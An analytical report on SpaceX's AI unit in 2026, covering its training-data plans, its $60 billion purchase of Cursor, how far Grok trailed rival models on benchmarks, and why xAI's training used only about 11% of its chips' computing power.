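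Managing this work is partly logistics, which suits an experienced operations manager. Hundreds of people need clear instructions, a steady supply of tasks, and checks that they judge answers consistently. If half of them reward short answers and the other half long ones, the model is trained on contradictory feedback. Identifying the expert knowledge the model lacks is harder, and Garabedian would have needed close contact with Gupta's and Li's teams to do it.

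SpaceX reportedly moved dozens more of its engineers to Grok in midsummer. They could have helped quite quickly with data pipelines, testing tools and the cluster, which resemble other large software systems. They were probably less able to replace the researchers who had left pre-training, at least in the first few months. The transfers also left SpaceX's own projects without these engineers.

At a company-wide meeting in August, Musk told SpaceX's staff that the company would also train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*. He said employees would "effectively be the parents of the AI" because it would inherit their ideas and beliefs.

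There is a practical case for this plan. Most engineering text on the public web presents finished results, such as manuals and papers. A company's internal records can also contain the failed designs, the arguments over them and the reasons for the final choice, and an AI developer would like its model to learn that kind of reasoning. No competitor has SpaceX's records. But internal documents are also full of mistakes and out-of-date instructions that someone has to sort out. US law also restricts the export of much rocket technology, so SpaceX would have to make sure that a public chatbot could not reveal it.

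SpaceX had not explained what employee information it would use or how it would handle it. Staff elsewhere had objected to similar plans. Meta began recording its employees' clicks, keystrokes and screens in April to train AI agents, and about 1,600 of them eventually signed a petition against it, according to Hong. Meta had told employees it would not use the recordings to judge their performance.

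In *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that SpaceX had also discussed buying customer records from failed companies. These records show how businesses work, and an AI agent meant to do office work could learn from them. But the customers never agreed to this, and Constantin points out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to.

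SpaceX's interest in such awkward sources suggests that it still considered good training data scarce five months after Nicolls appointed a new head of data. By then, however, it had bought a much better source of programming data.

### The purchase of Cursor

Anysphere, founded in 2022, launched its coding assistant, Cursor, in 2023. At first Cursor mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Later versions could take an instruction in ordinary English, find the relevant files in a large project and change them. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, cites the firm's earlier reports, which put Cursor's annualised revenue at $65 million in November 2024, $100 million in February 2025 and $200 million in April 2025. Cursor had its own models, called Composer, but it had grown largely by offering programmers other companies' models, including Claude.

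xAI began by hiring two of its people, Milich and Ginsburg, in March 2026. In April the two companies agreed to work together on tools for coding and other office work, and SpaceX obtained an option on the whole of Cursor. An option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price without an obligation to do so. According to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work.

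These terms made the purchase more likely. SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it decided not to buy, so buying would cost it only $50 billion more. In return for that commitment, it got several months to see how well the two groups worked together. It could also list its own shares first, and then pay with shares that had a market price.

SpaceX used the option on 16 June, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement by Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Dina (2026) noted in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that this was only days after the listing. SpaceX paid entirely in shares, so it could keep the cash it had just raised for data centres and other projects.

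Cursor's owners received about 389.29 million SpaceX shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. If these made up the whole $60 billion price, SpaceX valued each at about $154. It had sold 555.56 million shares in its listing for roughly $75 billion, or $135 each. Within about two months of going public, SpaceX had issued about 70% as many shares to buy Cursor as it had sold in the listing, which slightly reduced existing shareholders' stakes.

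The two companies released a model together before the deal closed. They introduced Grok 4.5 on 8 July to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. Musk compared it with the older Opus 4.7 and stressed its speed. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and SpaceX completed the purchase two days later.

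SpaceX's most immediate gain was a group of engineers who had already built a successful coding product. xAI badly needed them because it had lost its own head of coding in May. They were soon working on more than code. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August, while the purchase was still going through. Cursor had also been buying companies. It bought Graphite in December 2025 and announced the addition of Firetiger on 13 August, as The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported.

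Cursor's records of how people program may have been even more valuable. When a programmer asks for a change, the software can record the request, the surrounding code, the model's suggestion and whether the programmer kept it. If the programmer corrects two lines and accepts the rest, the correction shows where the model went wrong, whereas public code usually shows only the finished version. Thousands of these sessions could supply realistic tasks for Li's kind of post-training, with some evidence of what a good answer looks like.

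But much of this material belongs to Cursor's customers, and a company that uses Cursor to write its software may not want that software to help train Grok. In the weeks before Grok Bot's release, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training. The inquiry does not prove that it had, but it does mean that SpaceX could not treat everything on Cursor's computers as its own training data, however much it had paid.

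Cursor also brought users. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) notes that few businesses had adopted xAI's products before the deal. SpaceX could now offer Grok inside a program that many professional programmers used every day and pass their reactions to the training teams. This would work only if they chose Grok, and programmers who came to Cursor for Claude might keep using it there, or leave if SpaceX made that difficult.

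Cursor gained access to what it called the "largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor (2026) promised customers more capable models at a lower cost. The Next Web pointed out that the announcement included no change of leadership. It was therefore unclear how Cursor would fit into the organisation Nicolls had set up, where coding spanned at least four teams. Cursor had its own product, models and engineers, so in practice SpaceX's AI unit was going back to having one group that could handle coding from start to finish.

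### Buying what xAI had failed to build

Sceptics could say that SpaceX paid $60 billion because xAI had failed. In February, Musk promised a state-of-the-art coding model within two to three months. Less than three months later, SpaceX agreed an option to buy another company's coding business. Bloomberg reported in April that xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to program with Grok, while some of SpaceX's own engineers preferred rival tools.

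Cursor's price strengthens the criticism, because it was almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for all of xAI, including X and the data centres. A buyer who believed that xAI's own coding team would soon catch up had little reason to pay that much, and the departures in May made catching up less likely. The Information was only slightly less critical of the first joint model. It called SpaceX "late to the party", but accepted that the company was still trying to build an ordinary AI business as well as renting out its chips.

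The argument for the deal is that each company had what the other lacked. Cursor had customers and a popular product but needed computing power, while xAI had an enormous number of chips and could not make good use of them. Sacra compares the deal to SpaceX's approach to rockets, where it cut launch costs by making much of what it needed instead of buying from suppliers. If Cursor runs Grok, SpaceX keeps the money that would otherwise go to Anthropic or OpenAI for their models. It also sees where Grok fails and can train the next version to fix those failures. Building a comparable product from scratch might have taken years, and programmers who were happy with Claude Code would have had little reason to wait for it.

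The sceptics are right about the history, since a successful Grok Code would have made the purchase much harder to justify. But it can still be sensible to buy something after failing to build it, and the quick release of two joint models suggests that the cooperation worked.

SpaceX may not have needed to own Cursor to get this benefit. The April partnership already covered joint training, and Grok 4.5 came out more than a month before the purchase was complete. SpaceX could have paid $10 billion for the joint work and left Cursor independent. The other $50 billion bought lasting control of the engineers and the product, a share of all future profits, and the assurance that no rival could buy Cursor. Whether that was worth the money depends mostly on whether programmers stay with Cursor now that SpaceX owns it, and whether they use Grok in it.

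## How far Grok trailed its rivals

The Intelligence Index, the most widely quoted ranking of AI models, supports Nicolls's view that xAI was "clearly behind". Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives each model the same tests and combines the results into one score. On 17 April 2026, nine days after Business Insider reported the memo, it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 56.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It recommended treating these three as tied, because each score has a margin of error of about one point. xAI's best model, Grok 4.20, scored 49.

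At the end of that month, xAI released Grok 4.3, which scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which scored 60, so the gap with the leader had hardly changed.

Grok 4 took first place on the same index when xAI launched it in July 2025, as Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported. About nine months later, xAI trailed the leader by eight points.

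### Turning points into months

Analysts often convert a gap such as eight points into time, which is easier to picture. In March 2026 the forecaster Peter Wildeford ranked the main AI developers using test results and news reports. He estimated that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were virtually tied, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026). He thought the main Chinese developers were nine months behind and France's Mistral about a year and a half.

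Musk replied on X on 14 March that xAI would "catch up this year". He added that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second.

To calculate a lag from test scores, take a Grok model's score on its release date, find the date when a rival first reached that score, and subtract. Grok 4.3 makes a convenient example. Artificial Analysis published its result on 30 April, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the ranking as it stood on 7 June, gives the score as 53.2. The oldest model above it in that ranking is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with 53.6. OpenAI's model was already a threat to the index's new leader, Claude Opus 4.6, on 8 February, according to Provenance Brief's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). The calculation is then:

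30 April − 8 February = 81 days, or about 2.7 months

This is much shorter than Wildeford's seven months, partly because he was writing six weeks before Grok 4.3 came out. Measuring on release day also gives the smallest lag, because the lag then grows by a day every day until the company releases a better model. xAI's next major model did not arrive until 8 July, so by the same calculation Grok 4.3 was 4.9 months behind on 7 July.

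Even so, seven months looks a little harsh. Taken literally, it means xAI's best model in March was only as good as the leading models of mid-August 2025. Grok 4 had led the index a month before that, so xAI would have made almost no progress between then and March. But Wildeford did not rely on scores alone, and the news from xAI in March was mostly about departing founders and a failed coding product.

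### How the test changes the answer

Artificial Analysis revised its index between early June and early July, which lowered Grok 4.3's score from 53 to 38 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 61 to 56. The gap between them grew from 8 points to 18, although neither model had changed.

How far Grok appeared to trail its rivals depended on the version of Terminal-Bench used. In this test, a model does technical work, such as repairing software, by typing commands into a computer. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 had scored 88.4% on version 2.1, level with the leading models. SpaceXAI's own announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), reports that Grok 4.6 scored only 20.3% on version 4.0, which has harder tasks, against 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When most good models can pass most of a test, their scores are close even if their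 abilities differ.

The measured gap also depends on each model's effort setting. Customers can usually choose how long a model works on a problem before it answers, and more work costs more. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Grok 4.7 scored 31 at low effort and 35 at its highest setting, so comparing Grok's best result with Claude's worst would show no gap.

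Testers also have to decide which software to run a model in. A coding model needs a harness, a program that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. A good harness can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, so Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index for combinations of model and harness. According to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the index is the unweighted average of three tests, and the model gets three attempts at every task.

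Two testers can also get different results from the same model on the same test. SpaceX's AI unit reports 57.9% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Artificial Analysis measured 52.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SpaceX's AI unit reports 37.3% and Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%. A gap of two or three points between scores from different tables may therefore not reflect a real difference between the models.

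The research group Epoch AI partly solves the problem of changing tests by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that have taken several of them, so a good result on a hard test counts for more. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale is arbitrary, and Globaia explains that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

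Those two models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, a little under 14 months apart. If they roughly represent the best of their time, the leaders gained about 1.5 points a month, and a developer seven months behind would score about ten points lower. The conversion is rough because the pace of progress changes, but it is safer than comparing scores from two versions of the Intelligence Index. In November, Globaia stopped using that index for its chart of the AI race because only the newest models had scores on the latest version. Artificial Analysis had launched that version in October, along with its own long-term scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart.

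### From April to November

Grok's gap to the leader shrank from April to August and then grew sharply. The table gives Intelligence Index scores for each company's best model at the time. Only scores in the same row are safe to compare, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests between some dates.

| Date in 2026 | Grok | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok's gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
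| 17 April | Grok 4.20: 49 | Opus 4.7: 57 | GPT-5.4: 57 | 3.1 Pro: 57 | 8 |
| 30 April | Grok 4.3: 53 | Opus 4.7: 57 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 3.1 Pro: 57 | 7 |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.5: 54 to 56 | 50 or lower | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Below 61 | 2 |
| 27 October | Grok 4.7: 35 | Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | 23 |

The July figures come from two 2026 Artificial Analysis pieces, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* and *Four frontier launches in eight days*. GPT-5.5's score is given as a range because it ranked above Grok 4.5, which scored 54, and only Fable 5 scored above 56. Grok 4.7's score comes from *SpaceXAI*, a November Artificial Analysis page on the company's models. GPT-6 Astra was already available when the company released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, so at least 22 points of the 23-point gap existed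 at launch.

Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the July version of the index. Musk said it was three times as large as its predecessor and also credited data from Cursor. But it soon fell from fourth place. Within two days OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59, and on 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57.

Grok 4.6, released five weeks after Grok 4.5, came closest to the lead. Only Anthropic had better models, and Grok was level with OpenAI's best. Fable 5 was the first rival to reach Grok 4.6's score and had led the index since 9 June, so the lag on release day was 64 days, or 2.1 months. Grok 4.5's lag was at least 2.3 months, because GPT-5.5 was out by 30 April. Measured in time, Grok gained only slightly on its rivals between April and August. The more noticeable change was that xAI released new models more often, which left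 less time for the lag to grow between releases.

Grok's deficit grew from 2 points to 23, but the two figures are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis changed its tests three times in between. In early September it replaced the old Terminal-Bench with version 4.0. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra then led with 53 each, and Grok 4.6 was not among the six highest scorers, the lowest of which scored 47. In late October Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, which added new tests of coding and scientific research and dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Grok had done very well.

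One possible explanation is that Grok was good at office and customer-service tasks but weaker at the hardest technical work, and that the new index gave more weight to its weak points. This seems more likely than xAI having tuned Grok, deliberately or not, to do well on published tests. Artificial Analysis added more private tests in the autumn to prevent such tuning, but Grok 4.6 did well on private tests too. It was about level with Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, and came second on AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business applications.

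Grok's rank on the index, which depends less on the scale, also fell. In August only two models were ahead of Grok. By late October at least eight were ahead of Grok 4.7, including Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, had 36, one point more than the best Grok model, a difference within the margin of error.

Grok 4.7's lag in months is harder to estimate because most older rivals have no score on version 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% by its maker's measurement, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was at least 73 days old. That would put the lag at 2.4 months or more, no better than in the summer. An older Claude model may have reached that level first, which would make the lag longer.

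Grok's lag probably shrank a little up to August and then held or grew. The gap in capability on difficult technical work was clearly large by autumn. By mid-November OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place on the index, while Grok 4.7 was still the best model SpaceX's AI unit had on the market.

### Musk's forecasts and his admission

On 28 June, Musk wrote that early tests of Grok 4.5 showed performance "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). He did not specify which version of Opus. He also promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

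When Grok 4.5 came out ten days later, he made a more exact and more modest claim, calling it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.7 but much faster, according to The Information. The scores support the comparison with Opus 4.7. Grok 4.5 was two points behind Opus 4.8 in July, and Opus 4.7 had been four points behind Opus 4.8 on the older index.

Nicolls had set his staff the goal of matching Claude. By July they had matched Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had already replaced it, and it was no longer even the company's second-best model. Opus 4.7 had been on the index since 17 April, 82 days before Grok 4.5. By Musk's comparison, the lag was therefore 2.7 months, the same as for Grok 4.3.

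Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that in August Musk expected Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks and predicted that it would "exceed all current models". It took more than five weeks and fell short of that prediction. The announcement compares it with two rivals on seven tests. Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was current when Musk spoke, on five of them, but beat the newer Fable 5.1 on only three. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which had arrived two weeks earlier, but a separate chart of office work includes it, and Grok did better there.

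The table in the announcement may also slightly overstate Grok's progress. It compares Grok 4.7 at "xhigh" effort with Grok 4.6 at the lower "high" setting, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model work longer.

Musk spoke less confidently to Cursor's staff that same month. The Information headlined its report of the address "Grok Is Falling Behind", which suggests that the gap was growing. Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind", which could also describe a company that had started to recover. His words fitted the scores better in mid-August, when Grok 4.6 had just come within two points of the lead, but the headline was more accurate by October.

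His March forecast that xAI would catch up in 2026 came closest to being right on 12 August, when xAI could fairly be said to have caught OpenAI on the Intelligence Index alone. But catching up should mean staying level for more than a few weeks, and in late November xAI would have needed an exceptional new model to catch up by the end of the year. Its monthly releases had also stopped. After Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in July, August and September, Artificial Analysis still listed nothing newer on 22 November.

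### Where Grok was ahead

Grok led some tests even in the spring. Grok 4.3 had leading scores for following precise instructions and for resolving a telephone company's customer problems, scoring 98% on the latter. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, as measured by Artificial Analysis. This rate is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it can't answer a question correctly.

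xAI struggled to keep this advantage. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis considers this pattern common in larger models, which have more knowledge but also answer more confidently. Cross (2026) reported in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* that the hallucination rate had fallen to 29% by Grok 4.7, with 47% of answers correct.

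Grok's greatest improvement was in office work. GDPval-AA covers tasks from 44 occupations and uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. In April Grok 4.3 was 276 points below GPT-5.5. The formula gives its chance of producing the better piece of work:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(276/400)) ≈ 0.17

So it would have lost about five in six comparisons. By August, Grok 4.6 was behind only Opus 5 on an updated version of the test, though the difference between Grok and Fable 5 was not statistically significant. Grok also tied with Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), which relays a post that Musk shared.

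Grok 4.5 compared better with its rivals in coding than it did overall. In July it scored 76 on the Coding Agent Index running in xAI's own harness, Grok Build, about the same as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and one point less than Fable 5 in Claude Code. It cost about $2.50 per task, against $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, and used less than a third as many tokens as either. This was three months after Bloomberg reported that xAI had slipped behind in coding, and it is the best evidence that the work with Cursor was producing results. Within days, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on the same index.

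Grok 4.7 has some strong results in the company's table. It scored 64.0% in electrical engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 56.4%, and 19.6% on a set of legal tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 6.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5%. These results deserve less weight than independent ones, because a company can choose which tests to publish. But the table also includes losses, such as on CursorBench, a coding test from SpaceX's own subsidiary, where Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%.

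Price was probably Grok's clearest advantage during the summer. SpaceX's AI unit charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. An average Intelligence Index task cost $0.31 with Grok 4.5 and $1.80 with Opus 4.8, which scored only two points higher. Many businesses would choose the cheaper model for routine work, and for them Grok was hardly behind.

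The price per token stayed the same in the autumn, but most of the saving disappeared because Grok 4.7 used so many tokens on the harder tests. At its highest setting it scored 35, cost $7.77 per task and took 24 minutes. Opus 5.5 got the same score at its lowest setting for $0.98, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. The company advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast and half the price of comparable models, which may be true per token, but a customer's cost also depends on how many tokens each task takes.

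### Who used Grok

The figures on Grok's use in spring 2026 were worse than its benchmark scores. Bloomberg reported in April on SpaceX and xAI staff who preferred rival tools. They could see Grok's weaknesses in daily work, including ones that a benchmark might miss, such as losing track of a large project. But programmers also get used to a tool, so their preference may have outlasted its original cause.

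Demand from the US government was weak as well. In September 2025 xAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to offer Grok to any agency for 18 months for $0.42. By May 2026 few had taken up the offer, while agencies were using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* (2026).

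Price cannot have kept federal agencies from adopting Grok. Quality may have, but agencies had other reasons to hesitate. The campaign group Public Citizen had twice asked the government to suspend its use of Grok, citing racist, antisemitic and false answers. Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the Defense Department's decision to allow Grok on classified systems. An agency with these concerns might have rejected Grok even if it had topped every benchmark, so the weak federal uptake is not strong evidence about the model's abilities.

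Consumers were also losing interest in Grok, whose app downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. In a second-quarter survey of US consumers and workers, about 0.174% paid for Grok and more than 6% for ChatGPT. By these figures, Grok's rate was about one thirty-fifth of ChatGPT's, not the one-fifth given in The Next Web's summary line.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. People can use Grok free inside X, and some get more of it with a paid X subscription, which they may not count as paying for Grok. The 0.174% share is also imprecise, because even a survey of 10,000 people would have found only about 17 who paid. But no plausible correction would bring the two products close together. ChatGPT also had a year's head start and a much better-known name, neither of which depends on how good the current model is.

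All these figures date from before Grok 4.5. Businesses usually take months to test a new model and change their software, so Grok's higher scores in July would have brought it few new business customers by August. By the time businesses had finished testing, they would have been comparing Grok with the models that overtook it in September and October.

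## How little of its chips' computing power xAI used in training

xAI had plenty of GPUs but got unusually little training out of each one. The figure of about 11% that emerged after Nicolls's "embarrassingly low" memo is the company's model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is easy to mistake for the share of its chips that were switched on.

### How MFU works

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a training run. MFU is the arithmetic a run needs per second, divided by the most its chips could do per second. For a standard language model, the formula is:

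MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters that the token uses. The 6 is the number of operations each token requires per active parameter. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

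Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second.

Arithmetic needed: 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^24 operations

Peak speed: 10,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^18 operations per second

At peak speed the run would take about 607,000 seconds, or seven days. No real run gets near that.

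| MFU | Tokens per second | Length of the run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.8 million | 64 days | 15.3 million |
| 40% | 6.6 million | 18 days | 4.2 million |
| 50% | 8.2 million | 14 days | 3.4 million |

At 11% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), xAI takes over six weeks longer to train the same model than it would at 40%. It could make up the time with 3.6 times as many chips, but only if adding them did not lower MFU further.

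MFU also depends on which peak goes into the formula. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise 8-bit numbers. A run that reaches 22% of the lower peak therefore reaches about 11% of the higher one. It is not clear which peak xAI used.

### The 11% report

The Information reported around the start of May that xAI's MFU had been 11% "in recent weeks". A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low. The Information found the figure especially surprising because xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends.

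A competitor has some reason to make xAI look bad, but the 40% figure fits what other companies have published. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model, introduced MFU, and Meta published MFU figures for the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024.

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 6,144 of Google's own TPUs | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
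| Llama 3, on very long texts | 16,384 H100s | 38% |

These runs were easier than xAI's because they used far fewer chips than xAI had and neither model was a mixture of experts. That design usually lowers MFU because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the right part of the network. xAI's first openly released model, Grok-1, was a mixture of experts. xAI might therefore reasonably have expected an MFU below 40%. But Llama 3's MFU fell only two percentage points when Meta doubled the number of chips, and it would take a great many such drops to reach 11%.

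### The 550,000 chips and the 50% target

The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs. Many later accounts say that the company had 550,000 and planned to raise its MFU to 50%. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, which is based on The Information's reporting, makes both claims. Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* also attributes the 550,000 figure to The Information.

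Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* (2025) had already given the larger number, 550,000, for the GB200 and GB300 units that xAI planned to install at Colossus 2. These are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. In February 2026, Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, put the count at about 555,000 chips in *xAI Memphis Supercomputer Nears 555,000 GPUs in 2GW AI Arms Race*. xAI may have had about that many by spring, since 500,000 is a round number, but the count is unconfirmed.

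Mujtaba describes the 550,000 chips as a mixture of H100s and H200s, which is almost certainly wrong. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and around 30,000 GB200s in September 2025. xAI was filling its second site mainly with Blackwell chips.

The 50% target is no better supported. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC attributes it to Nicolls's memo and gives the deadline as "the next few months", whereas Mujtaba writes that there was no estimated timeframe. Business Insider, which saw the memo, reported only that xAI planned a significant improvement within two months. A 50% target would also have been extremely ambitious, because xAI would have had to multiply its MFU by about 4.5 and pass the published results for both PaLM and Llama 3 on a much larger system.

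Mujtaba also says that Meta and Google reach 43% and 46% across their fleets. These are very probably the Llama 3 and PaLM figures. If so, they come from single training runs in 2024 and 2022 and are not fleet-wide averages.

### What 11% does not mean

An MFU of 11% means that a training run did 11% of the arithmetic its chips could theoretically do, not that 89% of the chips stood idle. Every chip can be switched on and drawing power during such a run. Mujtaba blurs this distinction by writing that xAI could use only 11% of its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* comes closer, saying that 89% of the cluster's theoretical computing power was "going to waste". But by that measure Meta wasted 59% of its chips' computing power when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 of them, and most engineers would call its 41% MFU a good result.

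The 11% MFU figure measures how efficiently xAI used its chips in training. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* wrongly attributes it to weak demand, saying that the chatbot was using only 11% of Colossus 1's computing power. Answering users is inference, so a larger audience for Grok would not have made training more efficient. Grok may well have needed only a small part of Colossus 1, since its downloads were falling, but the 11% figure is not evidence of that.

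Machine Heart and others also say that xAI's 550,000 chips did the work of about 60,000. The multiplication is right:

550,000 × 0.11 = 60,500

But this compares xAI with a company whose chips always run at their peak, and no such company exists. To compare it with a rival at 40%, divide by that rival's MFU:

60,500 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 151,000

The Information's count of 500,000 chips gives about 138,000. Both results assume that all chips are equally fast and that the whole fleet was training, though some of it must have been answering users.

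On the same assumptions, xAI's fleet at 11% MFU could still do about eight times as much useful arithmetic per second as the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3. Low MFU made each version of Grok slower and more expensive to train, and it eliminated most of xAI's advantage in chips. But xAI still had enough computing power to train a large model, so low MFU can only be part of the reason Grok was behind.

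### Where the computing power goes

A training run loses time when its chips wait for data from one another. The training program usually makes many copies of the model and gives each copy different text. The chips running each copy calculate changes to its parameters, then average those changes with the other copies' before the next step so that all the copies stay identical. A large model also does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a copy exchange intermediate results many times within each step. If the arithmetic in a step takes three seconds and the chips spend another two waiting for data, the run loses 40% of its time. Good software avoids much of this delay by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest.

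Such delays were part of xAI's problem, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a blogger's summary of The Information's reporting. It cites limited bandwidth (how much data a connection can carry per second) and latency (how long a message takes to arrive) when xAI synchronised tens of thousands of GPUs.

Slow chips become a bigger problem as a training run uses more chips, because each step ends only when the last chip has finished. If each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of a brief delay in each step, about 1% of steps will be delayed with 1,000 chips and about 63% with 100,000.

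Failures waste more computing time than delays do. When a chip breaks, the run usually stops. Engineers or an automatic system remove the faulty machine, then the program reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the training done since that save. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half-hour. Meta still kept its run productive more than 90% of the time, so a company with good tools for finding faults and restarting can keep the lost time small.

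xAI's buildings probably added to the interruptions. The Information reported that the company's temporary power and cooling systems had reliability problems. SpaceX's draft prospectus presented the other side of this trade, saying that xAI had brought the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 into service for about a quarter of the usual industry cost. Saving money and months this way can be sensible for a company that is trying to catch up, but a power fault in the middle of a large run can stop thousands of chips at once.

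Memory speed also limits the chips. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. To use its full computing power, it has to do about 295 operations on each byte it reads. The large multiplications central to a language model easily reach this ratio, but many of the smaller calculations between them do not.

Memory capacity is also a constraint. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores a gradient and several running averages along with the parameter itself. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 trillion bytes, which would fill 20 H100s before the program stored any intermediate results. To save space, programs often delete those results and calculate them again later. The repeated arithmetic keeps the chips busy but isn't counted in MFU.

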